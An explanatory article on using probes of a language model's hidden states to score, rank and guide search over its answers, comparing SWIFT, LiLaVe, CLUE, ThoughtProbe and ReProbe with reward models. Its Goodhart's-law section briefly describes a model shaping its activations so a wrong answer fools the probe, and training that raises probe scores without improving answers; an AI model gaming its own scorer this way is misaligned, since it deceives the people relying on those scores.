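# Using a model's internal probe to guide search over its outputs, and what happens when the probe becomes the target

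## Probes, search and Goodhart's law

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation or hidden state. Activations can hold information that never appears in the written text, and since the mid-2010s researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to find out what information they contain. A probe maps an activation to a score, such as the probability that the reasoning so far is correct, without changing the model.

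Researchers first used probes to study models, and now also use them to guide search over model outputs. A model can write many answers to the same question, and researchers can use a probe's scores to rank them or to choose which unfinished ones to continue. Scoring takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. But a score that tracks correctness on ordinary text may stop tracking it once search or training optimizes for a higher score.

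### How a probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name. They attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and likened them to thermometers placed at many points. A thermometer should not heat the room, so the training of a probe must never alter the network. For a yes-or-no property such as "this reasoning is correct", a linear probe computes

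p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. The dot product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The logistic function σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability.

Suppose activations had three entries (real ones usually have thousands) and the probe had w = (1.2, 0.5, −0.4) and b = −0.9. A trace, meaning a complete or partial chain of reasoning, ends with the activation (2, −1, 0.5). The sum is 2.4 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.9 = 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. Another trace ends with (0.5, 1, 2), which gives a sum of −0.6 and a score of 0.35, so the probe ranks the first trace higher.

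The weights come from labelled examples. A researcher has the model solve many problems, stores the activation at a chosen layer and token, and labels each one 1 or 0 by checking the answer against the ground truth, which is the result that matters, measured independently of any score. Training then lowers the cross-entropy, a penalty of −ln p for an example with label 1 and −ln(1 − p) for one with label 0. If the first trace above was wrong, its score of 0.69 gives a penalty of 1.17, compared with 0.37 if it was right. Each update moves w by a small multiple of (y − p)h, where y is the label, so a wrong trace with a high score moves the weights away from its activation. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) takes a shortcut, computing its weights from an average displacement over fifty labelled examples, and scores an answer with one dot product. With either method, w is a direction in the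 space of activations, and the score rises when an activation moves along it, regardless of what caused the move.

Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one; guessing gives 0.5. Because activations from the same chain of reasoning are very similar, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests each probe only on questions left out of its training data.

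### Information that is present and information that is used

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain something correlated with correctness, but not what it is. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last prompt token predicts whether the code the model is about to write will pass its tests, with a mean AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gives 0.657. A correctness probe could therefore get part of its accuracy from prompt length, so the study subtracts the linear effect of length from the activations to see what remains.

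A second gap is between what a probe finds and what the model uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this among the method's main limitations, because researchers train the probe after the model, and nothing in that step tests whether the model relies on what the probe found. The experiments Belinkov reviews give mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used the gradients of a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences that test agreement, so it apparently used that information. Elazar and colleagues trained probes for properties such as parts of speech, then removed the directions these probes had found from the activations. Removing an accurate probe's directions did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training data in which a property was useless for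 the model's task, and probes could still learn to predict that property.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave a small model, Gemma 2 2B, sums of three-digit numbers and probed its activation at the equals sign. Their better probes recovered the first digit of the correct result more than 90 per cent of the time, on a set in which the model got half the sums wrong. The probes do not seem to have simply learned to add, because Sun and colleagues found that both operands are readable almost perfectly at the fifth layer, while the correct result becomes readable only much deeper. A probe that did the addition itself should have succeeded early. They suggest that the activation holds partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the model's output stage does not fully use. This is encouraging for using probes to select answers,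 since a probe that only repeated the model's own verdict would add nothing.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested whether a probe is more dependable when it reads a direction that the model itself uses. They asked models to judge programs with a Yes or a No, copied part of the activation from one run into another, and searched for the part that transferred the verdict when copied. On Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe confined to that part performed better when the programming language changed, by an average of 0.04 AUROC over the best method without causal information. The advantage did not carry over consistently to a second model or to a change of benchmark, so the question remains open.

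### Choosing among many answers

Suppose a model is asked what 8 pens cost at a shop that sells them for 3 euros each and takes 4 euros off any order above 20 euros. The pens come to 24 euros before the discount, so the correct answer is 20 euros. A careless solver forgets the discount and answers 24. The model writes five traces independently, and a probe scores each one.

| Trace | Final answer | Probe score |
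|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.52 |

Majority vote ignores the last column. It samples several traces and returns the most common final answer, which here is 24, by three votes to two. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They reasoned that correct traces reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. This assumption fails when several traces make the same mistake, such as forgetting the discount, but it holds often enough that sampling 40 traces per question raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Majority vote needs no scorer, so a scorer that costs money is worth using only if it gives better results.

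A scorer can weight each trace's vote. Wang and colleagues tried the weight that needs the least extra computation, the probability the model itself had assigned to each trace, corrected for length. This scored 74.1 per cent, no better than an unweighted vote, because the model gave right and wrong traces similar probabilities. A useful weight has to come from another source, and the model's activations are one candidate.

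Best-of-N samples N complete answers independently, then scores each one once and returns the one with the highest score, so its choice depends entirely on the scorer. In the example, it returns trace 2, which has the correct answer of 20. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a second language model as the scorer and had it rank 100 solutions per problem. They also combined best-of-N with voting by letting only the top-ranked solutions vote. If the top three traces in the table vote, 20 wins by two votes to one.

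In best-of-N, all N candidates answer the same question, so the probe has to distinguish good answers from bad ones within a single problem. A high overall AUROC does not guarantee that it can. Campos and colleagues found that their predictors of program correctness carried over to new benchmarks largely by detecting problems on which the model tends to fail, and had limited power to rank the candidates for a single problem. Such a predictor can help a user decide when to distrust the model, but it is of little help in choosing among candidates.

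Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial traces, extends each in several ways, scores the extensions, keeps the best and repeats. For example, a search might keep two traces and try three extensions of each. The model starts with only the question and writes three possible first steps: "8 × 3 = 24" (score 0.78), "check whether the order is above 20 euros" (0.61) and "8 + 3 = 11" (0.12). The search drops the last. The model then writes three second steps for each remaining trace, and the search keeps the best two of the six results. One of the six goes straight from 24 to "so the pens cost 24 euros", while another continues "24 is above 20, so the discount applies". If the probe works well, the careless trace scores too low to be kept. Once the traces are complete, the search returns the answer from the one with the highest score.

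The scorer now acts at every step, so its errors can affect the search at any point, and a good trace that gets a low score early on is permanently discarded. The search also needs a value function, which estimates how well things will turn out from the current partial state. A probe trained to judge whether a step is correct estimates only how good the state is now. A step such as "Check whether the order is above 20 euros" can contain no mistake and still make no progress.

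The standard scorer for partial traces is a process reward model, a separate language model trained to judge each reasoning step from its text. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical size at 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and this model has to run alongside the one that writes the traces. A process reward model can also score finished traces for best-of-N, for example by giving each trace the lowest score among its steps. A probe can replace it in either kind of search without a second language model.

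Search guided by a learned value function predates the use of probes for this purpose. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 using a tree search and a network trained to estimate the chance of winning from a board position. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) applied the idea to written reasoning. They fine-tuned a language model on partial proofs that ended in a good or a bad step, and used its log-probability for the word "correct" to guide a beam search. On a set of logic problems, accuracy rose from 78.3 to 88.1 per cent. The gain was about one percentage point on one-step problems and 25 points on five-step problems, which is consistent with the search catching errors before they spread.

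### Goodhart's law

In all these methods, the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the ground truth. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control the outcome. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens, calling the goal G and the metric M. For a correctness probe, G is whether the answer is right and M is the score.

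Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If M equals G plus a random error, selecting the highest M favours both a high G and a large positive error. When G and the error are normally distributed around zero with equal spread, the best estimate of G is half of M. The trace that a probe scores highest out of a hundred is therefore probably worse than its score suggests, but it is still likely to be better than an average trace. With normal errors, that advantage over the average remains however strong the selection. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher M goes with a lower G among the highest scores.

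Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection favors outputs so unusual that the score no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. A probe trained on ordinary traces may give its highest score to one that repeats "let me check" forty times, because its training data contained nothing similar. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because it sets in suddenly.

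Creswell and Shanahan's experiments seem to show an instance of Goodhart's law. Their own system has to pick its premises from a given list, but one of their baselines writes its proofs freely. On science questions with distracting statements mixed in, beam search raised this baseline's final-answer accuracy from 60.3 to 76.2 per cent, but the share of problems in which it made up facts also rose, from 23 to 40 per cent. This is probably because the value function's training examples of bad steps were made by swapping one listed statement for another, so it was never trained to reject invented ones.

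Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a system instead of selecting from it. Suppose longer traces have tended to be right and the probe has picked up on length. Instructing the model to write at length then raises the score but not the accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also uses answer length as its example, but applies the causal label even to merely selecting long answers. Manheim and Garrabrant would call that regressional or extremal Goodhart and keep "causal" for interventions. Their stricter usage is more helpful for probes because it separates search, which selects among outputs, from training, which changes the model.

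Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. A model aiming to get a wrong answer accepted could, with some knowledge of how the probe works, shape the activations behind that answer so that they score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models in its experiments as too weak for such strategies and warns that its results might not hold for models capable of them.

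Over-optimisation occurs when optimisation raises the proxy so far that the ground truth stops improving or gets worse. In an early example from Cobbe and colleagues, the accuracy of a 6-billion-parameter verifier rose with the number of solutions it ranked, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which are more likely to appear in a larger sample.

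### Frozen models and trained models

Search leaves the model frozen: its weights stay as they were when the researcher trained the probe. The activation is then a fixed function of the text, and so is the score. However many traces a search examines, it can only find texts on which the probe errs. Trace 3, with its answer of 24, scores 0.37 today and will score 0.37 after a million further samples. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms the search selects without intervening, which leaves room for the regressional and extremal kinds. (The adversarial kind would need a model that already had such aims before its weights were frozen.)

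Training changes the model itself, so the same words may produce a different activation after an update. Lifting trace 3 from 0.37 to 0.95 requires raising w · h by about 3.5, which an update can do without changing the wrong answer. The effect on the text depends on whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads. If later layers depend on it, moving the activation along it will also change what the model writes, perhaps for the better. If they do not, the update can raise the score without affecting the text, and Elazar's results suggest that such unused directions exist. Feder and colleagues, whose work Belinkov also reviews, deliberately kept updating a model against a probe to remove a chosen property from its activations, as a research tool. A training run that rewards a high probe score can do something similar without anyone intending it.

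Alain and Bengio protected the probe by blocking its gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight, from reaching the network. This works while only the probe is being trained, but not when its score is used as a reward in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to high scores, and it changes the model's weights without sending any gradient through the probe.

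## Ranking finished answers with a probe: SWIFT, LiLaVe and CLUE

The simplest way to use a probe on a frozen model is best-of-N. Each answer has hundreds of tokens, and each token has an activation at every layer, so the probe must reduce all of these to a single number to rank the answers. Three systems from 2025 do this differently. SWIFT learns a linear score for every token, LiLaVe runs decision trees on the last few tokens, and CLUE measures how close an answer is to the average of past successes.

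### From many activations to one score

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, first checked whether a linear method could work. They took traces that Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B had written for 3,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. For each trace and layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens. They then reduced the average to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and fitted a linear classifier to separate right traces from wrong ones. It classified about 80 per cent of held-out traces correctly at every layer. The model gets about 47 per cent of MATH problems right on a single try, so labelling every trace as wrong would be about 53 per cent accurate. Some of the classifier's advantage may come from recognising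 hard problems.

The scorer they then built, SWIFT (Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique), reads all layers together. For each token t it joins the activations into one long list h_t and computes a reward r_t and a gate g_t:

r_t = w_r · h_t + b_r

g_t = σ(w_g · h_t + b_g)

The score of the whole answer is the average reward, weighted by the gates:

R = (Σ g_t r_t) / (Σ g_t)

If an answer has three tokens with rewards 0.5, −2 and 3 and gates 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, R is 2.35 / 1.2, or about 1.96. The plain average of the rewards is 0.5, and R is higher because the third token has most of the weight. Removing the gates lowered SWIFT's average accuracy on MATH from 57.5 to 54.8 per cent. In the traces that Guo and colleagues print, the largest products of gate and reward tend to fall on numbers, on words such as "answer" and on the marker that ends the model's turn. In one trace, the model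 answers 100 minutes to a question about a download that takes 160, and the two most negative products fall on "100" and on the end marker.

Guo and colleagues trained a separate SWIFT for each model and dataset, using 6,000 questions with eight traces each and the cross-entropy penalty. For Llama-3.1-8B, h_t consists of 33 lists of 4,096 numbers joined together, one from the initial embedding and one from each of the 32 layers. With two outputs, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters for this model.

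LiLaVe uses much less of the answer. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) trained separate classifiers on five layers and on 64 token positions, half at the start of the answer and half at the end. The last tokens gave the best predictions, and the choice of layer made little difference. They chose the last 16 tokens at five layers, or 80 activations per answer. An ensemble of decision trees turns each activation into a probability that the answer is correct, and LiLaVe averages the 80 probabilities. The trees did better than logistic regression, the linear probe from the previous section, and better than two small neural networks. They trained on 1,000 questions per benchmark, with answers sampled at five levels of randomness.

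Their classifiers also did better than chance on the first few tokens of an answer, most clearly on MATH. The most likely explanation is again that the activations reflect how hard the problem is.

CLUE subtracts some of this out. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, work with models that write their reasoning in a marked block before the final answer. They record the activations at all layers where the block opens and where it closes, and take the difference Δh. Whatever the prompt alone put into the activations should largely cancel. They then average Δh over 10,000 correct solutions and over 10,000 incorrect ones, which gives two reference points, V_succ and V_fail. The distance from a new solution to either one is

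d(Δh, V) = (1/L) Σ_l ‖Δh_l − V_l‖,

where L is the number of layers and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. CLUE classifies a solution as correct if it lies closer to V_succ than to V_fail. For ranking, it uses only the distance to V_succ and puts the smallest first. Liang and colleagues call the method training-free, and it does avoid fitting weights by gradient descent, but it still depends on 20,000 labelled solutions.

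### Accuracy against full-size scorers

Guo and colleagues compared SWIFT with six open reward models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters that score an answer from its text. Skywork-Reward, which has 8 billion parameters, was the best of the six on MATH. The table shows the percentage of 500 MATH problems that best-of-N answered correctly.

| Model writing the answers | Scorer | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
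|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SWIFT | 39.0 | 49.8 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork-Reward | 39.0 | 43.8 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SWIFT | 47.2 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-Reward | 47.2 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| Ministral-8B | SWIFT | 51.0 | 57.8 | 61.6 | 62.8 |
| Ministral-8B | Skywork-Reward | 51.0 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 61.6 |

These gains partly address the worry about problem difficulty. A score that measured only difficulty would be the same for all N answers to a problem, so best-of-N would do no better than a random pick. SWIFT must therefore be separating good answers from bad ones within a problem. The size of its lead over the text-based models is less certain. With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the nine-point lead on Llama-3.1-8B at N = 64 is unlikely to be noise, but the 1.2-point lead on Ministral-8B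 could be. On the other five datasets, SWIFT's average lead over the best of the six ranged from 2.6 points on a set of algebra questions to 21.3 on CoinFlip, a simple task of tracking whether a coin still shows heads.

SWIFT also had an advantage because it was trained on answers from the same model, to the same kind of question, as those it was tested on. To account for this, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one of the reward models, EurusRM-7B, on SWIFT's training data. That nearly closed the gap on GSM8K and CoinFlip, but on MATH the fine-tuned model averaged 51.1 per cent and SWIFT 57.5. They lacked the resources for full fine-tuning and trained only a small add-on to the weights, so a fully fine-tuned reward model might come closer to SWIFT.

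LiLaVe's results are more modest. Piotrowski and colleagues compared it with two 8-billion-parameter verifiers, each trained on more than 250,000 examples. The stronger verifier had a higher AUROC than LiLaVe on three of five benchmarks, including MATH (0.90 against 0.88), and a lower one on the other two. This is still a good result for a scorer trained on about 5,000 examples per benchmark. LiLaVe also did better on every benchmark than asking the model to rate its own confidence from 1 to 10. However, it transferred unevenly to new material. It reached 0.84 on MATH after training on GSM8K, but only 0.53, which is close to guessing, on a set of simple linear equations after training on MATH.

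Piotrowski and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B read answers written by a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, and scored them from Llama's activations. The AUROC stayed within 0.04 of what a probe on Phi's own activations achieved, and on one benchmark it was higher. If the probe depended on information present only in the activations of the model that wrote the answer, the AUROC should have been much lower. Llama is the larger model, which complicates the comparison, but the result suggests that much of the signal is available to any capable model that reads the text. The main advantage of using the writing model's activations would then be that they have already been computed.

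CLUE's accuracy as a classifier should be compared with how often each model is right. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, CLUE correctly classified 80.9 per cent of Nemotron-1.5B's solutions, while GPT-4o, judging the final answers, was right on 58.6 per cent. Nemotron gets 45 per cent of its solutions right, so calling them all wrong would have scored only 55 per cent. For the stronger Polaris-4B, CLUE's accuracy was 81.1 per cent, but calling every solution correct would have scored 79.2 per cent. CLUE caught only about half of Polaris's wrong solutions.

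### What it costs to score an answer

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, one multiplication and one addition. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 14 billion operations per token, or 7 trillion for a 500-token answer. SWIFT on Llama-3.1-8B has 270,000 parameters, so it needs about 540,000 operations per token, or 270 million for the same answer, which is about 26,000 times fewer.

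The saving is smaller as a share of the total computation, because the 8-billion-parameter model also needs about 8 trillion operations to write the answer. Scoring the answer with a separate reward model nearly doubles that number, while the probe adds a few thousandths of one per cent. The computation needed to write 64 answers and score them with the reward model would be enough to write about 120 and score them with SWIFT. The reward model's disadvantage is somewhat smaller in elapsed time, because it can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, whereas the writing model has to produce them one by one.

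Piotrowski and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter verifier needed nearly 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU to score 1,319 answers to GSM8K questions, while LiLaVe needed 3.4 seconds on a laptop's processor, not counting the time to extract the activations. They estimate that the saving over the whole process, including generating the answers, is at most a factor of two when the verifier and generator are of similar size.

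The probe's advantage is even clearer in memory. At two bytes per parameter, the reward model takes up 14 gigabytes and may need a second GPU, while SWIFT takes up about half a megabyte. The activations take more space than the probe. For Llama-3.1-8B they come to 270 kilobytes per token, so storing them all for 64 answers of 500 tokens would take almost 9 gigabytes, but SWIFT doesn't require this. Its formula needs only two running totals, Σ g_t r_t and Σ g_t, so a program can score each token as the model writes it and then discard the activations. LiLaVe needs activations from the last 16 tokens, about 650 kilobytes per answer, and CLUE needs them at two points.

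All of this assumes that the software can return activations during generation. Piotrowski and colleagues warn that extracting them can slow generation considerably. Someone who has only the finished text must run it through the model again, which takes another 8 trillion operations and cancels the saving in arithmetic, but not in memory. Many commercial models do not expose their activations. For those that provide logits, the raw scores given to each possible next token, Guo and colleagues trained a version of SWIFT on the logits alone. It averaged 52.8 per cent on MATH, about as good as Skywork-Reward but well below the full SWIFT.

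### More samples, and the distance to the best one

SWIFT's accuracy rises quickly with N and then flattens. Going from 4 answers to 16 added 6.1 points on average, and going from 16 to 64 added 1.5. These averages cover three models and five of Guo and colleagues' six datasets, leaving out CoinFlip, where accuracy is close to its ceiling. Between 16 and 64 answers, accuracy fell for only one of the fifteen model-dataset pairs, Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, which lost one point.

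Several of the text-based reward models did much worse in the same experiments. On CoinFlip, Math-Shepherd picked correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B 62.4 per cent of the time at N = 4, 40.4 at N = 16 and 15.2 at N = 64. On the algebra questions, Ministral-8B's accuracy fell from 56.6 per cent with a single answer to 27.2 when EurusRM-7B, before fine-tuning, chose among 64. Cobbe and colleagues saw the same kind of over-optimisation, but at larger N. These results don't show that probes are immune to it, because SWIFT was tested on the same kind of question it had learned from, and Guo and colleagues stopped at N = 64.

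They also left out majority vote. Piotrowski and colleagues included it, with up to 16 answers per question, and best-of-N with LiLaVe fell behind it as the number of answers grew. Like Cobbe and colleagues, Piotrowski and colleagues suspect that the cause is wrong answers that happen to score highly. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, so one such wrong answer can be enough to make it fail. If one wrong answer in a hundred gets a very high score, the chance of having at least one is about 4 per cent in a set of 4 wrong answers and about 47 per cent in a set of 64.

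A weighted vote limits the damage, because a single high score adds only a little to the total for its answer. In the pens example, the three traces that answered 24 had scores of 0.41, 0.37 and 0.52, which add up to 1.30. The two that answered 20 had scores of 0.83 and 0.74, for a total of 1.57, so 20 wins despite having fewer votes. Weighted voting with LiLaVe was the best method on all four benchmarks that Piotrowski and colleagues tried. Its lead over a plain vote was largest on MATH. On their two sets of school problems, the lead was slight and shrank as the number of votes rose.

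The table shows accuracy in per cent with 64 solutions per problem. Liang and colleagues also report "Any correct", the share of problems for which at least one of the 64 solutions was right. This is the highest accuracy any selection method could reach.

| Model | Benchmark | Single answer | Majority vote | CLUE's first choice | Vote among CLUE's top 16 | Any correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
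| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 63.3 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 83.8 |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Polaris-4B | GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
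| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 94.9 |

Liang and colleagues highlight the first row. The AIME has 30 problems a year, and Nemotron found a correct answer at least once for 23 of them. CLUE's first choice was right on 20 and majority vote on 17. But CLUE's first choice beat majority vote in only four of the nine cases, tied in two and lost in three. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its first choice for Polaris-4B was worse than an answer picked at random. The reference points came only from mathematics problems, which may explain part of this.

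Voting among CLUE's 16 highest-ranked solutions worked better. It beat the ordinary majority vote in seven cases and tied it in two, although most of its leads on the AIME were one or two problems. As with LiLaVe, the probe is more useful for choosing which answers get a vote than for selecting the final answer.

On GPQA, CLUE's first choice falls 36 to 38 points below the ceiling with the two weaker models, and about as far below it with the strongest. This gap overstates what a better probe could gain, because the questions have four options and a set of 64 answers almost always includes a lucky guess, often with faulty reasoning behind it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so luck matters much less, and the gap ranges from about 3 to 23 points. Piotrowski and colleagues also found a large gap for LiLaVe, which they identify as the main room for improvement.

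### Sampling more only when the score is low

A score can also be used to decide how many answers to write. Piotrowski and colleagues call their version conditional majority voting. The model writes one answer and LiLaVe scores it. If the score is above a threshold, that answer is kept. Otherwise the model writes n more and takes a majority vote. If a fraction p of questions falls below the threshold, the model writes an average of 1 + pn answers per question. With n = 16 and p = 0.25, that is 5 answers, compared with 16 when every question goes to a vote. For the same total number of answers, conditional voting was more accurate than ordinary majority voting over a wide range of totals, especially the smaller ones.

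This use requires less of the probe than best-of-N does. The weakness that Campos and colleagues found in predictors of program correctness would do little harm here, because the score is only used to choose which questions should get more answers.

Piotrowski and colleagues used the same threshold to decide when the model should revise its work. Their prompt tells the model that its solution is wrong and asks for a new one. Sending this prompt after every answer lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 points, because the model gave up many correct answers. When they sent it only after low-scoring answers, accuracy rose clearly on linear equations and on the harder of the two sets of school problems, and rose less on the other two benchmarks. The best threshold differed between benchmarks, so anyone using the method would need labelled questions of the right kind to set it.

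## Scoring each reasoning step: ThoughtProbe and ReProbe

A probe can also score an answer while the model is still writing it, so a search can drop weak partial answers early and use its computation on better ones. ThoughtProbe does this with a linear classifier that separates step-by-step reasoning from immediate answers. ReProbe uses a small transformer that detects wrong steps, in place of a process reward model, to guide beam search.

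### Searching for step-by-step answers

In *ThoughtProbe*, Wang and Xu (2025) trained a probe to recognise when a model is writing out its reasoning steps, because models usually do better when they write them out. Given the pens question, for example, a model may write "24 euros" straight away, or it may begin with the steps, "8 pens at 3 euros each come to". Wang and Xu worked with three small pre-trained models, Mistral-7b, Gemma-2-2b and Phi-1.5.

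Wang and Xu sampled ten answers to each of a set of GSM8K questions and had GPT-4o label every answer as step-by-step or direct. This produced 1,245 step-by-step answers, averaging 132 tokens, and 1,868 direct ones, averaging 16. They then trained a logistic regression to predict an answer's label from the activation of a single token. They report performance above 80 per cent for each model's best layers.

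Wang and Xu describe the positive examples as correct reasoning, but the prompt they print has GPT-4o judge only whether an answer shows its steps. A trace that multiplies 8 by 3 and forgets the discount would count as positive. (In an earlier version, they used correct answers of more than 30 tokens as positives and wrong answers of fewer than 30 as negatives, which mixes correctness with length.) Among step-by-step answers, the correct ones tended to score higher than the incorrect ones, though not for every layer and type of activation. Wang and Xu also prove that a higher score implies a higher reward, but the reward in the proof is the preference for step-by-step answers that the classifier learned from, so the proof doesn't show that higher-scoring answers are more likely to be correct.

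The search runs in three rounds. In the first, it takes the model's ten most likely first tokens for an answer and keeps the three with the highest probe scores. In the second, the model continues from each of these three with ten different next tokens and extends each one to 20 tokens, always taking the most likely next token. The probe scores the last token of each extension, and the search again keeps the best three. The third round repeats the second. Wang and Xu's compute formula implies that every node keeps its own three best extensions, so the search ends with 27 branches. The model then completes each branch with up to 200 more tokens. It generates up to about 7,800 tokens per question, more than thirty times as many as for a single answer.

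ThoughtProbe adds up the final scores of all branches that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. This is the weighted vote from the previous section, except that the weights are logits (the sum w · h + b, before σ turns it into a probability). A logit can be negative, so an extra branch can lower an answer's total. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K. Tree of thoughts is a search that prompts the model to propose and evaluate the steps itself.

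| Method | Mistral-7b | Gemma-2-2b | Phi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, most likely token each time | 11.9 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Majority vote over independent samples | 17.1 | 7.6 | 25.0 |
| Prompt to think step by step | 26.2 | 16.9 | 7.2 |
| Tree of thoughts | 33.8 | 18.7 | 29.6 |
| ThoughtProbe | 38.2 | 20.6 | 37.4 |
| ThoughtProbe's branches, majority vote | 39.2 | 19.2 | 36.2 |
| ThoughtProbe's branches, highest score | 27.8 | 11.5 | 21.7 |
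| At least one branch correct | 85.4 | 79.7 | 84.3 |

ThoughtProbe beats tree of thoughts by 2 to 8 points. The 14.01-point lead that Wang and Xu claim for Mistral seems to be left over from the earlier version, and it doesn't take tree of thoughts into account. The scores contribute little to the final vote: across the three models and four sets of arithmetic problems, weighting the votes by score changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +2.4 points compared with an ordinary majority vote over the same branches. Returning the highest-scoring branch was much worse than voting, as it often was for LiLaVe and CLUE.

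The probe therefore seems to help mainly by choosing which branches to extend. When Wang and Xu switched the classifier to the three layers where it performed worst, Mistral's accuracy fell from 38.2 to 13.8 per cent, close to its accuracy with a single answer. But a probe that detects step-by-step writing is useful only for a model that often skips the steps. Many newer models write them out by default, and for these a search needs a way to identify the wrong steps.

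### How ReProbe scores a step

Ni and colleagues, who presented ReProbe at the ACL conference in 2026, worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They had it write each reasoning step on a line of its own. When a line is complete, ReProbe computes the probability that the step is correct:

1. It collects features for every token in the step. One version of ReProbe uses the hidden states of all layers. The other uses the logits of the most likely next tokens, together with attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each of the five preceding tokens.
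2. A linear layer reduces the features of each token to 512 numbers.
3. A single transformer layer combines information across the tokens of the step.
4. ReProbe averages the results over all tokens in the step, and a small two-layer network turns the average into a score.

The probe's transformer layer works only on the current step, but the model's activations depend on everything before it, so an earlier mistake can still affect the score. To find out which tokens affected the score most, Ni and colleagues replaced the features of one token at a time with an average and measured how much the score changed. The last token of the step had the largest effect in about 40 per cent of steps, and a full stop did in about 27 per cent. The last tokens also worked best for LiLaVe.

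Ni and colleagues report that ReProbe has under 10 million parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the hidden-state version if it simply joins all layers, because Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 4,096 numbers each, and reducing these to 512 numbers would take about 75 million weights. Even at that size, ReProbe would be roughly ninety times smaller than a process reward model with 7 billion parameters.

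The training problems come from PRM800K, a collection of mathematics problems that many process reward models were also trained on. Qwen3-8B wrote three traces of up to 256 tokens for each of 10,800 problems, about 32,000 in total. A judge model then marked every step as right or wrong. In one variant the judge was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and in the other it was Qwen3-8B itself. Ni and colleagues call the second variant self-supervised, but Qwen3-8B was given the reference answer when it marked its own steps, so the labels still contain outside information.

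Ni and colleagues put the cost of annotation at 200 dollars per model, but this figure is uncertain because they also write, in their discussion of limitations, that labelling 32,000 traces with DeepSeek-R1 cost more than 2,000 dollars. Training the hidden-state version took about 4 hours on an Nvidia GH200 GPU. The attention-and-logit version took about 32, because extracting attention weights rules out the fastest software for computing attention. The procedure must also be repeated for every new model, since a ReProbe trained on one model's internal states does not work on another's.

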